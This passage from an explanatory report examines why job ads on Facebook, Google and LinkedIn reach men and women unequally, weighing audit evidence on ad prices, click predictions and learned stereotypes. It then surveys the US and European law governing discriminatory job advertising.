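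The trials are also an imperfect guide to ads. They added recommendations for people who were mostly already using an employment service, whereas Facebook ads often reach people who aren't looking for a job. Those people are less likely to apply, but also less likely to find the opening another way. Neither trial was designed to compare men and women.

Other experiments show that the effect depends on what people see and who they are:

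- Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists*, changed the recommendations on Timee, a Japanese app for one-off shifts. The usual system promoted the listings that workers were most likely to save, many of which had few shifts to offer. When the new system favored listings with unfilled shifts, more workers found work, although they saved no more listings than before. The test compared only two prefectures.
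- A French website that combined personal recommendations with general advice on job hunting had no effect on whether people found work, according to AMSE, the economics school at Aix-Marseille University.
- In *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026), suggesting occupations to job seekers raised their applications to those occupations by 21%, but only among people who were not pessimistic about their prospects. Pessimists largely ignored the suggestions, though they did send more unsolicited applications and found work more often.

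The last result suggests that balanced ad delivery may not bring many more women to an engineering firm if they expect it to reject them.

Some evidence suggests that women would be wrong to expect rejection from jobs aimed at men. In March 2019, a job board in the Chinese city of Xiamen removed labels showing whether an employer wanted a man or a woman. Kuhn and Shen (2021), in *What Happens When Employers Can No Longer Discriminate in Job Ads?*, found that women's share of call-backs for jobs that had asked for men then rose by 63%, from roughly 5% to 8%. Many women had not been applying for jobs that employers were willing to consider them for. Women could already see these ads before the labels were removed, so the study tests the effect of being discouraged, not of missing an ad. Most of the change was in lower-paid jobs, and there was little in strongly gendered ones such as electrician.

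Trying to attract women can also backfire. Fleischman and Saxena (2025), in *Distorted Signals and Evaluator Bias*, worked with an organization in Malawi that was hiring field officers to advise farmers. In some areas its posters included a graphic meant to encourage women. The number of female applicants did not rise detectably, and the organization hired fewer women there than elsewhere. The researchers think the posters led less qualified women to put more effort into showing soft skills, for example by listing extra references, and that the staff screening applications gave these signs too much weight when judging women. The weaker candidates then took interview places from stronger ones and failed the tests.

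It is therefore plausible that women who miss job ads send fewer applications and get fewer of those jobs, but nobody yet knows how many fewer. The case against unequal delivery is strongest for people with few other sources of information. In the Swedish trial, the effect of a recommendation on where people worked was twice as large for those who were young, unemployed or less educated.

### A wrong without a wrongdoer

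A critic could say that if no one intended the gap, it is bad luck rather than an injustice, like a storm that closes the road to a job interview.

Datta and colleagues admit that they lack the facts to say who is to blame, and that perhaps nobody is. If Google made it easy for the advertiser to exclude women and the advertiser did so, they would blame both. If the advertiser got around Google's safeguards by targeting traits that go with being male, they would blame the advertiser alone. If Google's system chose men without being asked, they would blame Google. They think it more likely that Google lost control of a huge automated system than that it broke its own policies on purpose.

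Who should fix a problem is a separate question from who caused it. A shop owner doesn't make the ice on the pavement outside, but can reasonably be expected to salt it, because the owner knows it is there and can easily deal with it. Google and its advertisers are in a similar position. The researchers point out that, unlike outsiders, each has enough information to check what the other is doing.

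The comparison with a storm also fails once someone has measured the gap. Nobody can stop a storm, but a platform can change how it delivers ads, and an employer can ask for a report on who saw them. If they know that women are missing a job ad and could correct this at a reasonable cost, they can be blamed for choosing not to.

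## What causes the gap: prices, predicted clicks or learned stereotypes

Someone who thinks every gap in job ads is wrong can condemn one without knowing its cause, but needs to know the cause to correct it. For most other people, the cause also affects whether the gap is fair. If other advertisers outbid an engineering ad for women's attention, nobody has judged women less suited to the work. If the platform correctly predicts that fewer women will click, the employer gets good value and may pass Becker's outcome test, although the women who would have clicked still lose out. If the platform underrates women's interest because of a stereotype it learned from past data, the employer also loses out by missing women who would have responded, so even someone who cares only about efficiency should want the mistake corrected.

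### What each cause would look like in the data

Researchers can separate these causes, up to a point, by changing one thing about an ad and watching who sees it.

| Test | If rivals' bids cause the gap | If accurate predictions cause it | If a learned stereotype causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run ads on different subjects at the same time | All have about the same gap | The gaps differ | The gaps differ |
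| Change only the picture | The gap stays the same | The gap changes if men and women respond differently | The gap changes even if they don't |
| Show the ad to men and women at random | Click rates can be equal | The favored sex clicks more | The favored sex has less of a lead than the platform assumed, or none |

Running several ads at once with the same audience and budget provides the comparison that Lambrecht and Tucker's field test lacked, because the ads all face the same competing advertisers. It is much harder to tell an accurate prediction of clicks from a stereotype, because both depend on what the ad is about and an advertiser sees click rates only for the people the platform chose to show the ad to.

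### Budgets and pictures on Facebook

Ali and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on Facebook ads to separate the causes. To test the effect of prices, they ran the same ad with daily budgets of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50, several times at each level. Men made up more than 55% of the people reached at the lowest budgets and less than 45% at the highest. The share of men fell as the budget rose, whether the ad targeted all US Facebook users or a random sample built from made-up phone numbers.

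Crowding out would produce this result, because an advertiser with more money can afford to reach more of the people who are expensive to reach. But the test doesn't completely isolate the effect of prices. A larger budget would also have brought in more women if Facebook had predicted that they were slightly less likely to click, since a higher bid makes up for a lower prediction. Ten percentage points is therefore a high estimate of the effect of prices on this ad.

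The content of an ad made a much larger difference. Ali and colleagues added the parts of their bodybuilding and cosmetics ads one at a time. With only a web link and a blank picture, the bodybuilding ad's audience was 48% male and the cosmetics ad's was 40% male. Adding the headline and text hardly changed this. Once the pictures were added, the bodybuilding ad's audience was 91% male and the cosmetics ad's was 5% male. Both ads faced the same competing advertisers, so bids for women can't account for the 86-point difference.

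The researchers also swapped the two pictures after the ads had run for about six and a half hours. Within an hour, the ad with a mostly male audience was reaching mostly women, and vice versa. Men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly, so Facebook was probably reacting to the new picture rather than to viewers' behavior.

To check, they took five pictures likely to appeal to men and five likely to appeal to women, and made copies that were 98% transparent. People saw a blank white square, but Facebook's software could still read the picture in the file. The transparent copies reached nearly the same mix of men and women as the originals. When the ads were targeted at every user in the United States, about 60% of the people shown ads with the masculine pictures were men, compared with about 45% for the feminine ones.

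People couldn't see the pictures in these ads, so Facebook must have sorted the ads by what its software associated with the pictures, not by how people reacted to them. Those associations were wrong in this case, since everyone saw the same white square. They may be right for most ads, because a photo of a weight bench probably does attract more men. The test doesn't measure how often they are wrong.

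The size of the target audience mattered too. When the ads targeted a random sample of phone numbers, the masculine and feminine pictures reached audiences only about 4 points apart, compared with 15 points when they targeted all American users. Ali and colleagues had expected this, because a larger target audience gives the system more people to choose from. If that is right, the automated audiences that Meta now sets by default could widen gaps by letting the system choose from a wider range of people.

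### What the job ads could and couldn't show

Ali and colleagues advertised 11 kinds of job, each with five pictures: a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman, and a scene with no people. They ran the ads for 24 hours with the same target audience and budget, and chose clicks as the objective. The lumber and supermarket ads had the most extreme gender splits, in opposite directions, but the janitor ads also reached an audience that was more than 65% female.

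The share of men in the audiences for the lumber and supermarket ads differed by 75 percentage points. If prices change that share by ten points at most, they explain only a small part of the gap.

The audiences for house and apartment ads differed little by sex, but considerably by race. This suggests that the system responds to how strongly a subject is associated with one sex, and that this affects job ads more than housing ads.

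The researchers could not tell from the job ads whether Facebook had accurately predicted who would click. Fewer women than men may want to cut timber for a living, and more men may have the skills. To find out, the researchers would have had to show the lumber ad to men and women at random and compare their clicks.

### Two employers, one job

*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) ruled out differences in skill by advertising real vacancies in pairs. Both jobs in a pair needed similar qualifications, but one employer, or its industry, had a larger share of women.

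| Job | Employer with fewer women | Employer with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's, where 98% of drivers are men | Instacart, where more than half of drivers are women |
| Software engineer | Nvidia, where 19% of all employees are women | Netflix, where 35% of technical staff are women |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive, in an industry where women hold 17.9% of these jobs | Reeds Jewelers, in an industry where women hold 62% |

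In February 2021 they ran each pair of ads on Facebook and LinkedIn. They repeated each test with three audiences of roughly equal numbers of men and women, drawn from North Carolina's voter records. They gave each ad a $50 budget and a neutral picture, such as the company's logo, and asked the platform to find people likely to act on it.

The researchers compared the share of women in the audiences for two driver job ads, one for Domino's and one for Instacart. Suppose 52% of the people online that day are women, but shops selling clothes outbid employers for some of them, so that a typical job ad reaches an audience that is 44% female. Both driver ads should then reach that same share. If the Domino's audience is 35% female and the Instacart audience is 50% female, the shops' bids can't explain the difference, because the shops were bidding against both ads. Differences in skill can't explain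 it either, since the two jobs require the same skills.

On Facebook, the Domino's, Nvidia and Leith job ads each reached a smaller share of women than the ads they were paired with. This happened in all nine runs, and every difference was statistically significant. Ad delivery skewed in the same direction as the gender makeup of the existing workforce, even though the paired jobs required the same qualifications.

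Imana and colleagues then asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible. The gaps shrank, but seven of the nine were still significant. An employer that asks for applicants therefore probably widens the gap, but it has little control beyond that. Facebook's system produces a gap even when the employer hasn't asked it to predict who will apply.

Pairing doesn't rule out a difference in interest between men and women. Women might prefer driving for Instacart, perhaps because they know other women who do it, and Facebook might have predicted this correctly. Imana and colleagues don't think such a preference would excuse the gap, because preferring a job is different from being qualified for it.

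Prices could still have a small effect if one ad in a pair was more attractive to everybody. In the auction from the discussion of crowding out, rivals bid up to $0.60 per thousand impressions for men and up to $0.90 for women. An ad worth $0.60 for either sex wins all the men and two-thirds of the women, so its audience is 60% male. An ad worth $0.90 wins everyone, so its audience is half male. The male share differs by ten percentage points even though the platform predicts the same response from men and women. But this could explain the Facebook results only if Instacart, Netflix and Reeds each happened to have the more popular ad in its pair. If either ad in a pair were equally likely to be the more popular one, the chance of that would be one in eight.

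### Why LinkedIn looked different

On LinkedIn, eight of the nine differences were too small to be significant, and the ninth only just passed the threshold. With nine tests at the usual 5% level, there is a 37% chance that at least one will pass by luck. Imana and colleagues published the counts for one of their audiences, which give these shares:

| Ad on LinkedIn | Impressions to men | Impressions to women | Share to women |
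|---|---|---|---|
| Domino's | 241 | 233 | 49% |
| Instacart | 194 | 232 | 54% |
| Nvidia | 232 | 258 | 53% |
| Netflix | 240 | 272 | 53% |
| Leith Automotive | 145 | 160 | 52% |
| Reeds Jewelers | 192 | 166 | 46% |

The driver ads differ in the direction of the stereotype, the sales ads in the opposite direction, and the engineering ads hardly at all. With so few impressions, a difference must reach six to eight points to be statistically significant. The test is good evidence that LinkedIn had no gap close to the size of the one between Facebook's lumber and supermarket ads, but it could easily have missed a gap of five points.

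It may have missed more than that, because LinkedIn doesn't tell advertisers whether men or women saw an ad. Imana and colleagues worked around this by targeting only men in half of North Carolina's counties and only women in the other half, then inferring each viewer's sex from the county where the impression appeared. LinkedIn hides counties with very few viewers, so they couldn't classify between 31% and 44% of these impressions.

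Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, shows that errors in this kind of guess can make an audit miss a gap that exists. A simple case shows why. If one ad reaches an audience that is 60% male and another reaches one that is 40% male, the true difference is 20 points. Now suppose the auditor guesses each person's sex correctly 80% of the time. The first audience will appear to be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% male, and the second 44%. When errors are equally common for both sexes, the rule is:

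measured difference = true difference × (2 × accuracy − 1)

At 80% accuracy, the auditor sees only 12 of the 20 points and may dismiss them as chance if the sample is small. An auditor who knows the error rate can correct for it with a method Heidemann proposes.

The LinkedIn test was open to such errors because LinkedIn matched the voter records to its members by name alone. A man on the list could be matched with another man of the same name in a "female" county and counted as a woman. Facebook reported viewers' sex directly, so part of the difference between the two platforms could come from how sex was measured.

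But I'MTech's *Social media*, an article from a group of French engineering and business schools, describes several projects by the economist Grazia Cecere that found a preference for men in the ad systems of Facebook, Snapchat, Twitter and LinkedIn. LinkedIn's apparent balance therefore needs more testing before it can serve as a model for other platforms.

### Mechanics, receptionists and chefs

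The campaign group Global Witness ran simpler tests outside the United States. In 2021 it placed four Facebook ads for real British vacancies, asking only that they be shown to adults in the UK, according to The Independent's *Facebook accused of allowing sexist job advertising by campaign group*. In 2023 it extended the tests to France, Ireland, the Netherlands, India and South Africa, the news site Ekklesia reported. For the Dutch test, it ran nine gender-neutral ads linked to real jobs over about a month, according to the Curaçao Chronicle.

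| Test | Job advertised | Who saw the ad |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 2021 | Mechanic | 96% men |
| UK, 2021 | Nursery nurse | 95% women |
| UK, 2021 | Pilot | 75% men |
| UK, 2021 | Psychologist | 77% women |
| Netherlands, 2023 | Receptionist | 97% women |
| Netherlands, 2023 | Chef | 79% men |
| Six countries, 2023 | Mechanic | 91% men |
| Six countries, 2023 | Preschool teacher | 79% women |

These results extend the American findings to other countries. The gaps again run in both directions, which higher prices for women can't explain. Facebook showed the chef ad mostly to men, whereas a system that followed old ideas about women and cooking would have shown it to women. This suggests that the system had learned from who holds or looks for such jobs.

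The tests are weaker evidence about how common large gaps are, because Global Witness chose several jobs strongly associated with one sex. In reply to the British results, Facebook said that its system tries to show people the ads "they will be most interested in". Global Witness's published shares of viewers don't show whether Facebook predicted those interests accurately, because they don't show how the people who missed the ads would have responded. The Dutch tests did lead to a ruling against Meta in February 2025, as Dotto (2025) reported in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*.

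### Teenagers at 101 French schools

Teenage girls don't control household budgets, so advertisers have less reason to pay extra for them than for adult women. Ads aimed at teenagers therefore help test whether prices cause the gap. For *STEM and teens* (2018), Cecere, Jean and colleagues advertised a French computer science school on a popular social network in March 2017. They ran 101 campaigns at once, one for each high school, and paid for impressions instead of clicks.

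Boys received an average of 241 ad impressions per school, age group and day, and girls received 213. A thousand impressions cost €0.395 for girls and €0.389 for boys, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Cecere and colleagues concluded that prices didn't cause the gap and suggested that the system had learned a stereotype about girls and science.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. As with the science careers ad that Lambrecht and Tucker ran, the average price covers only the auctions the school won, so it can be the same for both sexes even when rivals bid more for girls. More importantly, the ad reached almost the same number of each sex, an average of 47.3 boys and 47.1 girls. The gap was in how often they saw it, which was about four times each for girls and nearly five for boys. The same pattern would appear if boys opened the network more often.

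In about half of the schools, chosen at random, the ad said that its salary figure was the average "for women". This didn't significantly raise girls' share of the impressions, but it reduced the average number of impressions per school, age group and day from 246 to 205. The later, published version, *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic bias* (Cecere, Jean and colleagues, 2024), however, concludes that a message directed at one sex tends to narrow the gap, although fewer people see the ad. It also finds that the length of the text affects how widely the network shows an ad, so the extra words may explain part of the drop in impressions.

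### The pictures employers choose

If Facebook uses an ad's picture to decide who sees it, an employer can influence who sees a job ad through its choice of picture, without changing the audience settings. *Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook* (Nagaraj Rao and Korolova, 2023) examined ads for truck drivers and nurses collected from Facebook's public ad library in January 2023. Among 159 companies whose truck driver ads showed people, 57% showed only men, while five companies showed only women. Among 259 whose nursing ads showed people, 42% showed only women, while four companies showed only men.

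This doesn't prove that employers were trying to exclude anyone. About 92% of American truck drivers are men, so a company that photographed one of its drivers at random would usually show a man. Of the 33 companies that used just one picture, 76% showed a man, a smaller share than in the workforce. Among companies with at least 15 different pictures, including five or more of people, men appeared in 83% of the pictures of truck drivers and women in 71% of the pictures of nurses. Both figures were also below the corresponding shares in the workforce.

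A picture can do harm even if it only reflects the workforce. It may discourage women who see the ad, and it may lead the platform to show the ad to fewer women. Nagaraj Rao and Korolova illustrate the second effect with earlier results on race. A lumber ad showing a white man reached an audience that was 72% white, while the same ad showing a Black man reached one that was 45% white. An employer that ran two ads with a white man for every one with a Black man would reach an audience about 63% white, even if it had targeted equal numbers of each group.

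Employers can change their pictures quickly. In 2021, women made up 45% of the people pictured in the job site Monster's ads for engineers, but only 28% in its ads for technicians. By 2022 Monster was mostly using a single picture of a mixed group, and women made up about two-thirds of the people pictured in its ads for each job. Meta's ad library doesn't show who saw these ads, so nobody outside the company knows whether the change led Meta to show them to more women.

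### Newer audits and a changed system

Most of this evidence comes from small campaigns that researchers or activists placed themselves. Corpus and Koenecke instead studied a real one, the state agency's Google search ads for people starting businesses. In 2024 the agency ran two versions for 31 weeks with the same kind of ad, search terms, budget and location. It had Google maximize clicks in one version and, in the other, the number of visitors who went on to use a resource on the agency's site.

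| What the agency asked for | Men's share of impressions | Who responded more often |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 55.0% | Men |
| Use of the site's resources | 48.6% | Women, slightly |

Rivals were presumably bidding about the same amounts against both versions, so prices don't explain the difference between the versions. Each sex received more impressions in the version it responded to more, which fits a system that allocates impressions by response rate. Corpus and Koenecke offer this explanation only as a hypothesis, because they couldn't see Google's auctions. The second version also didn't consistently favor either sex from week to week.

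Their later campaigns give a rough idea of the price effect. In early 2025 they spent almost equal sums on clicks from ads aimed only at men and ads aimed only at women, so that Google couldn't move money from one sex to the other. Men still received 52.2% of the impressions, because impressions to women cost more. In this campaign, prices therefore seem to have raised men's share about two percentage points above an even split. All these shares exclude people whose sex Google could not identify.

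The older Facebook results need more caution because Meta has since introduced a system to even out the delivery of job, housing and credit ads, as a result of a legal settlement with the US government. According to Nagaraj Rao and Korolova, the system covered only housing ads in January 2023, and Corpus and Koenecke date the full system to 2024. The American tests of 2019 and 2021 are still the best evidence of how Facebook's ordinary delivery works, but they don't show how many women see an American job ad now. They are more relevant to ads that the system covers only if the advertiser opts in, such as the agency's ads for help with starting a business.

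### How much each cause explains

For job ads on Facebook before the correction, content mattered far more than prices. Prices probably shifted the audience by up to ten percentage points toward men, while Facebook's judgment of the ad's content could shift it several times as far in either direction. Price is most plausible as the main cause when the gap is modest and the ad's subject is only weakly associated with one sex. Lambrecht and Tucker's science ad might be such a case, although science is associated with men.

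The best recent evidence on Google comes from a single campaign and suggests that prices had a small effect on the gap and the advertiser's goal a somewhat larger one. Datta and colleagues found coaching ads on Google that were split far more unevenly between men and women, but they couldn't determine the cause because they used simulated browsers. On LinkedIn, the evidence rules out a large difference in the gender split of ads for similar jobs, but not a small one.

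We don't know how much of the content effect comes from accurate predictions. The test with invisible pictures showed that Facebook relied on associations that were false for those ads, and the paired job ads showed that it reproduced differences between workforces that had nothing to do with skill. Neither experiment measured how many women would have clicked on the ads they didn't see. It is reasonable to guess that the predictions were mostly right for ads about bodybuilding or cosmetics. The case for a learned stereotype is much stronger when two delivery jobs are nearly identical, although a real difference in interest could explain part of the gap.

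### The experiment a platform could run

A platform could find out what causes the gap by setting aside a small share of ad slots, say one in a hundred, to show a job ad to men and women at random. The clicks would measure each sex's interest without the auction influencing who saw the ad. The platform could then use its records of ordinary auctions to calculate who would have won if the bids or predicted clicks had been different.

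Suppose an employer bids $1 a click. The platform predicts that 2% of men and 1.2% of women will click, but the random slots show that the true rates are 2% and 1.8%. The best rival's score is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to 4 cents for each man, and from zero to 5 cents for each woman.

| Auctions recalculated with | Men who see the ad | Women who see the ad | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 50% | 24% | 26 points |
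| The same rival bids for women as for men | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| The same rival bids, and women's true click rate | 50% | 45% | 5 points |

In this example, prices account for 6 points of the gap, the platform's mistake about women for 15, and a real difference in interest for the remaining 5. The split depends somewhat on the order of the steps. If the platform corrected the click rate first, the mistake would account for 12 points and prices for 9. Either way, an auditor could see that the mistake contributed most to the gap.

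Outsiders can't do this, because they can't see the rival bids or the predictions, or make a platform ignore its own auction. The platform could let independent researchers design the test and publish only totals for men and women, which would protect users' privacy and keep individual advertisers' bids secret. The platform would need to record applications as well as clicks, because an employer wants to know who will apply, and a woman may click out of curiosity without wanting the job.

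## Where the law draws the line between products and opportunities

Lawmakers decided which ads to regulate most strictly long before anyone could measure why men and women see different ones. In the United States, Congress wrote separate rules for jobs, housing and credit, and left most other goods to the states. The EU has strict rules for work and looser ones for goods and services. In both places, an advertiser needs a much better reason to keep a job ad from women than to keep an ad for maternity clothes from men. But lawmakers wrote these rules with employers, landlords and newspapers in mind, and a platform that chooses who sees someone else's ad isn't quite any of these.

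### Separate columns for men's and women's jobs

Until the early 1970s, many American newspapers printed job ads in separate columns for men and women. The *Pittsburgh Press* labeled its columns "Male Interest" and "Female Interest". It told readers that most jobs appealed more to one sex than the other, and that it separated the ads for readers' convenience.

Pittsburgh's human relations commission ordered the paper to stop. A city ordinance forbade employers to discriminate by sex, and forbade anyone else to help them do it. The paper argued that the order violated freedom of the press, but the Supreme Court upheld it by five votes to four in *Pittsburgh Press Co. v. Pittsburgh Commission on Human Relations* (1973). The majority held that the First Amendment does not protect ads for illegal hiring, and that the headings helped employers signal an illegal preference even when the ads themselves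 were neutral.

The newspaper's notice to readers resembles Facebook's reply to Global Witness that its system tries to show people the ads that will interest them most. But a woman in Pittsburgh could read the men's column, while a woman on Facebook doesn't see the ads that went to men unless she thinks to search Meta's public ad library.

Section 704(b) of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the federal rule on job ads. It forbids employers, unions, employment agencies and joint labor-management committees to publish a job ad "indicating any preference, limitation, specification, or discrimination" based on sex. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, came to treat this as a flat ban on separate job-ad columns for men and women, according to Datta and colleagues' 2018 legal study of the Google coaching ads.

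An employer may still advertise for one sex if sex is a "bona fide occupational qualification", meaning that the job requires someone of that sex. European law allows similar exceptions. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) gives the example of a women's clothing brand that recruits only women as models for its advertising. The maternity shop could therefore advertise for a female model, but not for a female accountant. Customers' preferences do not normally justify an exception. In 1971 a federal appeals court rejected Pan American's policy of hiring only women as cabin attendants, although the airline had evidence that passengers preferred them.

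An employer can break the rule without wanting to exclude anyone. Datta and colleagues cite a 1983 case, *Capaci v. Katz & Besthoff*, in which an employee had chosen how to place job ads "to achieve the best results", based on her experience of which sex would be more interested. The court accepted that she was not carrying out a policy against women, but still found a violation. A platform that uses predicted clicks to decide who sees a job ad is doing much the same thing with more data.

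### Why Google was probably not liable

In the AdFisher experiment, Google showed the coaching ads nearly six times as often to male browsers as to female ones. But Datta and colleagues concluded that neither Google nor the coaching company was likely to be liable under section 704(b), because the section applies only to the four kinds of organization it lists. The company sold advice and didn't promise anyone a job, so it probably wasn't an employment agency. Google probably wasn't one either, because it doesn't regularly find workers for employers, which specialized job sites arguably do.

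This leaves a gap in the law. If an employer asks a platform to show a job ad to everyone, but the platform shows it mostly to men, the employer has expressed no preference, and section 704(b) may not apply to the platform.

State law may fill some of this gap. California, New York and Pennsylvania forbid any person to aid or abet discrimination in employment, much as the Pittsburgh ordinance did. Federal housing law is also broader than Title VII, because its ban on discriminatory ads applies to everyone. Datta and colleagues placed a housing ad aimed at interests that stood in for gender, to see how easily an advertiser could get around Google's controls. The ad ran for about a day and was shown more than 23,000 times, 75% of them to men.

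Even where the law applies, someone has to show that an ad "indicates" a preference. Courts go by what an ordinary reader would understand, regardless of the advertiser's intent. That standard works badly for a neutrally worded ad that most women never see, because the men who see it may not realize that women aren't being shown it. Datta and colleagues reply that it would be odd to ban a column openly labeled by sex but allow the same sorting when the label is hidden. They also cite rules and cases that treat the choice of where to advertise as evidence of discrimination. In one case, a court counted a city's refusal to publicize its jobs outside a mostly white county as such evidence.

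Their reply is persuasive when an advertiser or platform sorts people by sex. It is weaker when other advertisers' bids cause the gap, because nobody has then expressed a preference about who should get the job. Datta and colleagues concede that an ordinary user might think an ad was aimed at their sex even when it went to everyone, so the test may be too broad.

Platforms can also invoke Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, as Facebook did in the Liapes case. Courts let the classified ads site Craigslist rely on it when users posted discriminatory housing ads, because nothing in the service encouraged them to. They denied that protection to Roommates.com because the site had required users to state their sex and sexual orientation and built the answers into their profiles. Datta and colleagues argue that a platform loses the protection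 if it steers ads toward or away from one sex without the advertiser's instructions. Five years after their paper, the California appeal court took a similar view of Facebook's tools.

### From the advertiser's choice to the platform's

In March 2019, Facebook settled lawsuits by civil rights groups and a union, the Communications Workers of America. It agreed to stop advertisers from targeting job, housing and credit ads by gender, age or postal code in the United States. Later that year, the EEOC found that employers had broken the law by using Facebook to hide job ads from women or older people. Facebook extended the limits to Canada and then to Europe. Dotto reports that they cover more than 40 countries and territories in Europe.

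The settlement put job ads under a different rule from ads for clothes. It also nearly ended the simplest kind of discrimination, in which an employer ticks a box marked "men". But its advertising limits applied only to targeting, not to how Facebook then chose which users saw each ad.

Real Women in Trucking, a group representing female truck drivers, complained to the EEOC about those choices in December 2022. Its complaint, *Real Women in Trucking v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Romer-Friedman and Ebadolahi, 2022), cites more than 75 job ads that employers had placed on Facebook. An ad for truck drivers in North Carolina was open to all adults, but 94% of the people who saw it were men and 5% were women. The audience for a fleet mechanic ad in Chicago was more than 99% male, and the audience for an ad for hospitality and food service jobs at a health care facility was 83% female.

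Real employers placed these ads, which in one respect makes them better evidence than ads placed by researchers. But they are not a representative sample. Facebook publishes a breakdown by gender only for ads it classes as about social issues, elections or politics, and these job ads were in that class, some perhaps by mistake. Nobody outside the company can tell whether other job ads had similar audiences.

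Romer-Friedman and Ebadolahi compare the results with Facebook's figures on job seekers, 54% of whom are women. Women made up a smaller share of the ad's audience than of American truck drivers, about 8% of whom are women. Meta could reply that few female job seekers want to drive trucks, but that would not fully explain the result.

In its complaint, the group compares Facebook's system to recruiters in the 1960s who labeled jobs "male" or "female", and argues that women are worse off now because they can't see the ads at all. To win under section 704(b), the group would have to overcome the problem that Datta and colleagues identified and show that the section applies to Facebook. The EEOC doesn't publish filings in such cases (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination*), so outsiders can't follow the complaint's progress.

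### The federal retreat since 2025

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, directing federal agencies to make disparate-impact cases a low priority. That September, the EEOC instructed its staff to close disparate-impact complaints. Neither step changed Title VII. Congress wrote disparate impact into the law in 1991, so workers can still take such cases to court on their own.

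The effect on a complaint about job ads depends on which legal argument it uses.

| Argument | What the complainant must show | Effect of the federal retreat |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised preference | The ad, or the way someone placed it, signals a preference for one sex | None directly, because this is not a disparate-impact claim |
| Disparate treatment | The employer or platform used sex to decide who saw the ad | None directly |
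| Disparate impact | A neutral rule put women at a disadvantage without a good enough reason | Workers have to sue without the EEOC's help |

The retreat weakens complaints about crowding out the most. If women miss a job ad because clothing shops outbid the employer, nobody has treated them differently because of sex or advertised a preference, so they can only claim disparate impact. These cases are also the hardest for workers to bring alone. Workers would need to see the rival bids, but the EEOC can demand a company's records before anyone has filed a lawsuit.

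Real Women in Trucking is in a better position because it alleges that Facebook's algorithm relies on gender itself. But Meta has since been removing gender from the models that deliver American job ads. If a gender gap in delivery persists after that, complainants will find it harder to prove disparate treatment and will depend more on disparate impact, an argument that federal agencies have abandoned.

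Plaintiffs can also sue under state and local law. *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* (Brody, 2025) describes a lawsuit in Washington, D.C., alleging that Meta delivers ads for colleges according to race. In July 2025 the city's Superior Court refused to dismiss any of the claims. It held that the alleged conduct, if proved, would be both disparate treatment and disparate impact under the D.C. Human Rights Act. Meta might also have deceived users by saying that it showed them the ads most relevant to them as individuals, if it actually chose ads based on the average for their group.

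Brody used to lead the legal team behind the case, and the court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true. The case is also about race, but discrimination by sex can violate the same act. The reasoning applies to any platform that defends a gap by pointing to average demand.

Brody finds a precedent in *Henderson v. United States* (1950). A railroad had reserved ten tables in its dining cars for white passengers and one for Black passengers, which roughly matched the average demand from each group. The Supreme Court said that matching average demand was "no answer to the particular passenger who is denied service". A woman who wants to drive a truck could make the same objection if she isn't shown a job ad because of a prediction that most women don't want that work.

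### The European test for maternity clothes

EU Directive 2004/113 forbids sex discrimination in goods and services available to the public, including ordinary products. The European Court of Justice struck down the directive's exception for insurers in the Test-Achats case, but a business may still provide something only or mainly to one sex if it has a legitimate aim and its means are "appropriate and necessary". The directive's preamble gives examples of legitimate aims, including shelters for victims of violence, privacy, single-sex sports and the promotion of equality.

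The maternity shop hardly needs this exception to sell its clothes, since it will take an order from anyone, including a husband. The directive also does not apply to "the content of media and advertising", so it does not cover the shop's slogan or its photos of pregnant women.

It is less clear whether choosing who sees an ad counts as content. A court could treat delivery as part of the advertising and leave it alone, or as a service that the platform provides to its users. If a court did apply the test to the shop, it would probably reason as follows:

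1. The shop's aim is to avoid paying for ads that nobody will use, which is an ordinary commercial purpose and may or may not be weighty enough by itself.
2. Showing the ads to women is a suitable means, because nearly all the buyers are women.
3. Whether it is necessary depends on the alternatives. The shop could advertise to people who search for maternity clothes, but it would miss women who aren't searching yet. It could also try to find out who is pregnant, which would be a greater intrusion than using sex.

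The shop would probably win, mainly because a man's claim would probably fail before reaching any of these steps. A man who doesn't see the ad has lost nothing he could use, so he would struggle to show that he was in a comparable position to a pregnant woman or that the shop had put him at a disadvantage. An investment firm that hid its ads from women would have the same commercial aim but a much weaker case, because women can use the product just as well as men.

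Member states can go further than the directive. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that their anti-discrimination laws are only partly alike. In Ireland, a public body can challenge discriminatory advertising before the Workplace Relations Commission, the tribunal that hears equality complaints. According to the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission's *Advertising & Gender Discrimination*, a person can also complain directly if an ad affects their access to employment. Irish law therefore distinguishes job ads from product ads partly by who can bring a case.

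### The Dutch ruling against Meta

In 2023, Global Witness and the Dutch women's rights organization Bureau Clara Wichmann asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality watchdog, to investigate Facebook's job ads. On February 18, 2025, the Institute ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe, had indirectly discriminated by sex when it showed job ads to users in the Netherlands.

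The evidence came from the Global Witness tests. According to the claimants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, the petition highlighted the ads for receptionists, which had gone almost entirely to women, and the ads for mechanics, which had gone almost entirely to men (*Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*).

A few ads for strongly gendered jobs would not prove much about Facebook's job ads in general. But under European equality law, the claimants only had to present facts from which the Institute could presume discrimination. Meta then had to show that there was none or that it had a good justification. This rule matters a lot when only one side has the data. Global Witness could not see whether rival bids, accurate predictions or a stereotype had caused the gap, and it didn't need to, because Meta could find out.

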